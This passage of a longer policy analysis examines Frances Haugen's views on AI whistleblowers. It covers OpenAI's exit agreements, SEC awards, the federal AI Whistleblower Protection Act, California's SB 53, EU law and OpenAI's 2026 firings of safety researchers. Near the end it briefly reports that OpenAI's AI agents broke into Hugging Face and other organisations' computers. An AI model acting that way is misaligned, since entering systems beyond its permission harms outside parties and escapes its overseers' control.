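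The complainants wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell all past and present employees about their rights. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint but did not say what it would do. Five senators wrote to Altman that July, and Grassley wrote in August to ask about any SEC investigation and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. According to AIWI, the public still does not know whether the SEC took any action.

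Even a complete victory would have done little for Kokotajlo, because Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It does not protect criticism of a company in a newspaper or on a podcast, which was the freedom he had risked his equity to keep.

### What connects Haugen to the OpenAI employees

The August 2024 radio interview took place a month after the complaint became public, so Haugen had an obvious opportunity to discuss it. The Wikiversity summary covers only social media. Other people drew the connections between her and OpenAI's employees.

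The Washington Post mentioned Haugen only as an earlier technology employee who had complained to the SEC. In June, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a fuller comparison, describing a pattern across the technology industry. A company sets up a team to address the harm its products might do, executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and some of the team's idealistic employees speak out. The company then disbands the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. According to the article, this pattern produced Haugen as a whistleblower at Meta and had now reached the AI industry.

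The parallel is a good one, at least for the teams. Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity in 2020. OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to work out how to keep highly capable AI under control. Saunders told the Senate that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources, and that the team no longer existed.

Haugen came forward with Facebook's own research, while the signatories published a letter that contained no internal evidence. Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, that it was "tricky" to give details because of his confidentiality agreement. When Casey Newton, one of the hosts, told him that his warnings were not connecting with ordinary people, Kokotajlo answered that the public evidence was enough to understand the dangers without OpenAI's secrets.

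That answer is in tension with Haugen's argument and the letter he had just signed, because if public evidence is enough, NDAs matter less than both suggest. The two positions can probably be reconciled, since public evidence can show that advanced AI is risky in general but not that a particular company ignored a particular test. Haugen's disclosures were powerful because they showed what a particular company had done.

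Haugen's most concrete link to the OpenAI dispute is Lessig. He had also represented her, according to Gazetteer SF, and by mid-June 2024 he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees. Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024), in *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*, confirm that some of the letter's signatories were his clients. Kokotajlo said that Lessig offered to help him for free after the Vox story, and that he then recommended Lessig to others. Neither account gives Haugen any part in this, and sharing a lawyer with the signatories is not evidence of what she thought of their letter.

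Haugen also spoke about secrecy in October 2026, in connection with *The Social Reckoning*, a feature film inspired by her time at Facebook. "It's not free to keep a secret", she told Cadwalladr, adding that people are human beings first, citizens second and employees only third. The quotation as published names no industry, and it applies to AI employees only in the sense that it applies to everyone with a troubling secret. Still, OpenAI's exit agreements put a price on speaking and left out the burden that, in Haugen's view, silence places on the employee.

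### How much secrecy AI companies can justify

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. Saunders expected foreign adversaries to try to steal advanced AI systems, and the weaknesses he described at OpenAI would have made theft easier. Federal prosecutors have since charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He has only been charged, and bugging a meeting is very different from whistleblowing. But companies that face such risks will not give up confidentiality agreements, and the Right to Warn signatories did not ask them to.

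Haugen does not seem to have asked for that either. Her reported complaint is that NDAs bind the only people who know how the systems work, and exceptions for serious risks could largely address it. Security is a reasonable defence of an NDA that covers a model's code, but a poor one for a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising a company even over facts that are already public.

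The difficult cases are those in which the secret is itself the danger, such as security holes like the ones Saunders described. An engineer who published one would help thieves, but if she said nothing, it might stay open. She could avoid both problems by telling a regulator or the board in confidence, provided someone there acted on it. This is a good argument for the anonymous process in the letter.

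A contract can also silence people even if it is unenforceable. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, won a $27 million settlement for Google employees who said the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. He told The Washington Post that employers have learned that leaks can cost far more than lawsuits, so they are willing to take the legal risk. Bullock and Arnold say employees may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit that the company would lose. Compulsory arbitration, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, makes this worse because if one employee defeats an unlawful clause, her colleagues may never hear about it. AIWI calls it a common tool for keeping corporate misconduct private.

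Better exit terms also don't help people who lose their jobs. In autumn 2026, more than two years after OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clauses, it faced criticism for firing safety researchers. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the firings showed AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

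## What does Haugen want done for AI whistleblowers, and how far has it been done?

Haugen wants laws that protect AI employees who speak out, award programmes that would also pay for their lawyers, and practical help for people deciding whether to come forward. California and the European Union have enacted some of these protections, and Congress is considering more. None of these measures offers awards, and Haugen does not appear to have publicly endorsed any of them.

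### Protection, money and practical help

In a 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal, summarised by GRC Report, Haugen argued that whistleblowers need legal and financial support, particularly from programmes that pay awards for tips. She said these programmes "aren't just about rewarding individuals", because they also fund the legal needs of people who risk their careers. Her own case cost Whistleblower Aid well over $250,000.

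She set out her wider views that November in a foreword to Dawkins and Pender (2024), *Technology-Related Whistleblowing*, a guide for workers in Australia. Public safety still depends heavily on people being able to inspect products and the factories that make them, she wrote. Until the public can inspect digital systems too, whistleblowers will be "one of the few cracks of light". Some of her examples involved AI. One company had trained its AI on thousands of Australians' chest X-rays without their knowledge, and others had used personal photos of Australian children. (She credited reporters with exposing these cases, so they are better evidence that companies hide things than that only a whistleblower can reveal them.)

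In the foreword, Haugen asks for "a safe environment for whistleblowers to make protected disclosures" and does not mention awards. She thought knowing one's options was the first step, and the guide mostly explains those options, including who can receive a report, whether an NDA matters, and when a worker can go to a journalist or a member of parliament. It also directs readers to a free and confidential legal service. Haugen commended the guide "most highly", which she does not seem to have done for any AI whistleblower bill.

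Employees of AI companies can now get similar help from AIWI, the organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. It offers introductions to lawyers who often work for free and grants for legal defence (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, 2026). AIWI also lets employees put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An engineer who is unsure whether a strange test result is dangerous could ask one of them before she risks her job.

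Haugen's most recent statement came in an interview on 7 October 2026 for Here & Now, a national radio programme. WFAE and other stations published it under a headline describing help for whistleblowers as "the best hope to rein in AI". The written summary covers only her Facebook disclosures, so it is unclear whether she meant help from the law, award programmes or lawyers.

### How awards work

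The SEC's award programme is the obvious model. Someone who voluntarily gives the agency original information can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

A whistleblower who might win an award can hire a lawyer long before any money arrives, because the lawyer can agree to work for a share of the award. A lawyer who took 30 percent of the smallest award in this example would earn $1.5 million, six times the $250,000 that Whistleblower Aid had spent on Haugen. But a lawyer on these terms earns nothing if there is no penalty, and so will prefer cases that look likely to produce one. Haugen's might not have been such a case, since no SEC penalty against Facebook seems to have followed it.

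An employee who reports a danger, however serious, would get nothing from the SEC if it involves no violation of securities law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically offers awards only when it passes broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. An award programme for AI safety would need either rules that companies could be fined for breaking or another source of money.

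Critics of awards worry that large prizes attract weak tips. The usual reply is that the SEC pays only for information that leads to a successful case. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* adds that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 percent, of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the argument. Its figure is good evidence that the best tips are worth a great deal, but someone still has to review the weak ones. That could be a real problem for AI safety, where telling a serious warning from a mistaken one may take experts weeks.

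Another objection is that awards tempt employees to go straight to the government when their company could have fixed the problem faster. The SEC's rules are meant to prevent this. If an employee reports internally and takes the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the day she told the company, and using the company's own channels can increase her award. But Dodd-Frank protects her from retaliation only once she has written to the SEC, so writing to the SEC before she tells her manager is safest for her job.

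### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would provide much of the legal protection Haugen wants. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The article praised the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, only "to an extent". Congress had enacted none of these proposals by then. Grassley's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

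The bill covers current and former employees and contractors at private and publicly traded companies. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI. They could also report a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger broke no law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers this the bill's most important feature.

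Employees could also report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. William Saunders described almost exactly this kind of weakness at OpenAI. An engineer who found such a lapse could tell her manager, a regulator or a member of Congress without having to show that it broke a law or put anyone in danger.

If an AI company punished a whistleblower, she could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to federal court, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay, and her legal costs.

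Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable law requires. Suppose an employee warns that a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and her company adds a weak filter and fires her. The company could then say that it had responded appropriately, so the law did not protect her.

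This burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that she is reporting a violation. Her belief could presumably extend to the quality of the company's response. But only a court could settle this, and she would have to decide before then whether to speak.

The bill's treatment of NDAs is also weaker than it first appears. Senator Chris Coons's office said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs discourage people from going to the government. According to Bloomberg Government, the bill would override nondisclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements. It would do so by making an employee's rights impossible to sign away, but it would not forbid companies from including such clauses. A company could still write an agreement that appeared to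 ban all reporting, and an employee who believed it would stay silent. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans attempts to impede a report.

The bill also would not override an NDA for someone who went to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were plainly futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They concede that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Without such a change, the bill would not protect an employee for going to the press, as Haugen did.

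The bill offers whistleblowers no awards, and double pay may be less generous than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court leaves that out of her lost pay, doubling the rest gives her $557,000 for each year she was out of work, which is what she would have earned anyway. A court could award other damages, but Gitau and colleagues note that the case law on equity she has not yet earned is thin and contested. They want the bill to include equity explicitly.

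They also point out that the bill would leave two groups exposed. Researchers at outside organisations that test AI models may work under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so they are neither its employees nor its contractors. An engineer on a work visa could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and the other signatories of a coalition letter considered such protection essential. They feared that Congress would override state AI laws and remove the protection before replacing it.

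But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger they report must also involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A safety researcher who found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would probably qualify. A software engineer who found the same thing by accident might not, and neither would a researcher who thought a model might lead 30 people to kill themselves.

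The law is stronger on contracts. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make or enforce any agreement that stops these employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself, to the authorities or to the right people at the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the law a step in the right direction but favors the federal bill, which would protect more people for a wider range of disclosures. "Illusion" seems too strong, because SB 53 protects the people most likely to find a catastrophic danger, though it does little for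 anyone else.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Some months earlier, the EU's AI Office had opened a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first anywhere to specialise in AI. The directive protects reports of a danger only if it involves a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored one might well be breaking the law. An employee in Europe could therefore report many dangers that an American employee would struggle to show are covered by any statute.

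The directive also protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the public faces imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law probably would not help her much if her American employer fired her.

| Measure | Covers legal dangers? | Overrides NDAs? | Pays awards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | No | Yes, for reports to the SEC | Yes, 10 to 30 percent |
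| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, for protected reports | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only catastrophic ones, and only for some staff | Yes, for protected reports | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Only if ignoring them breaches EU law | Yes, for necessary disclosures | No |

Haugen has called Europe's whistleblower laws one of her proudest results, but that remark was about the laws in general.

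### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on how employees can raise concerns. OpenAI's policy offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

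These promises could help an employee whose manager is the problem. But the company largely decides who investigates, whether the complaint has merit and what to tell the person who made it. It can also rewrite the policy. SB 53 limits this discretion a little by requiring an anonymous channel. The company still decides which conversations with outsiders break its confidentiality rules, and employees can lose their jobs over that decision, as OpenAI's recent firings show.

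*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) gives the sequence of events. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have was "a great idea". About two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after that, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

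OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The public cannot tell who is right, and a published policy does not help much when the two sides disagree about whether the employee followed procedure.

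Retaliation is hard to prove. Tech Policy Press describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law should presume retaliation unless the company can show otherwise. California already has a similar rule.

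### Are whistleblowers the best hope?

The case for the "best hope" headline is that the alternatives barely exist yet. The White House accord is voluntary, and Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Turner and colleagues argue that under such a system a company shares only what it wants to. An auditor with a legal right to see test results and interview staff would be much harder to mislead. (Koch founded AIWI and also co-wrote both Gitau and colleagues' analysis and the Tech Policy Press article, so these three sources are not independent of one another.)

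OpenAI's incidents in 2026 also suggest that outsiders can discover problems without a whistleblower. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, and outside investigators discovered at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. But outsiders could discover these incidents because the agents had reached other organisations' computers. If a model does something alarming inside a company's test environment, outsiders will probably never know unless the company or an employee tells them.

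Haugen still supports other remedies. In the foreword she wrote that "we need many accountability levers" and that leaving everything to regulators would be unfair and ineffective. In the same week as the radio interview, she called for more openness about how platforms rank and recommend content (Soave, 2026, *Whistleblower Frances Haugen Trashes Facebook's Flawed Fact-Checkers*). *Facebook whistleblower* (Connor, 2026) quotes her contrasting Meta's products with coffee mugs, whose paint any environmentalist can check for lead. Both interviews were mainly about social media, but the argument applies at least as well to an AI model that a company has not released. She may have meant that whistleblowers are the best hope *for now*.

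Disclosure laws would also make whistleblowers more useful. If a company must publish its safety tests, an employee who knows that a result is false or missing can report a definite breach without having to persuade anyone that a legal product is too dangerous. A regulator could then fine the company and award the employee a share of the fine. This would solve much of the problem that Haugen's award proposal faces in AI, and it is a good reason to pass transparency laws first, as she recommended in Australia in 2023.

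A whistleblower's report must also reach someone who understands it. The SEC's lawyers and accountants are well placed to judge whether a company misled its investors, but not whether its safeguards against biological weapons are weak. A regulator with technical staff could judge that. If it could also demand the company's test records, an employee might only need to tell it where to look, rather than spend her last weeks at the company photographing her screen.
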